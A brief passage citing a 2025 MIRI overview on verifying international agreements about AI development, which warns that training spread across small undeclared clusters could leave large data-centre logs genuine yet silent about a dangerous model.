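*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), another overview from MIRI, warns that better algorithms and training spread over many locations could make verification much harder. If a state could train a dangerous model on scattered clusters too small to require declaration, the logs at its large data centres might be complete and genuine but contain no trace of that model.
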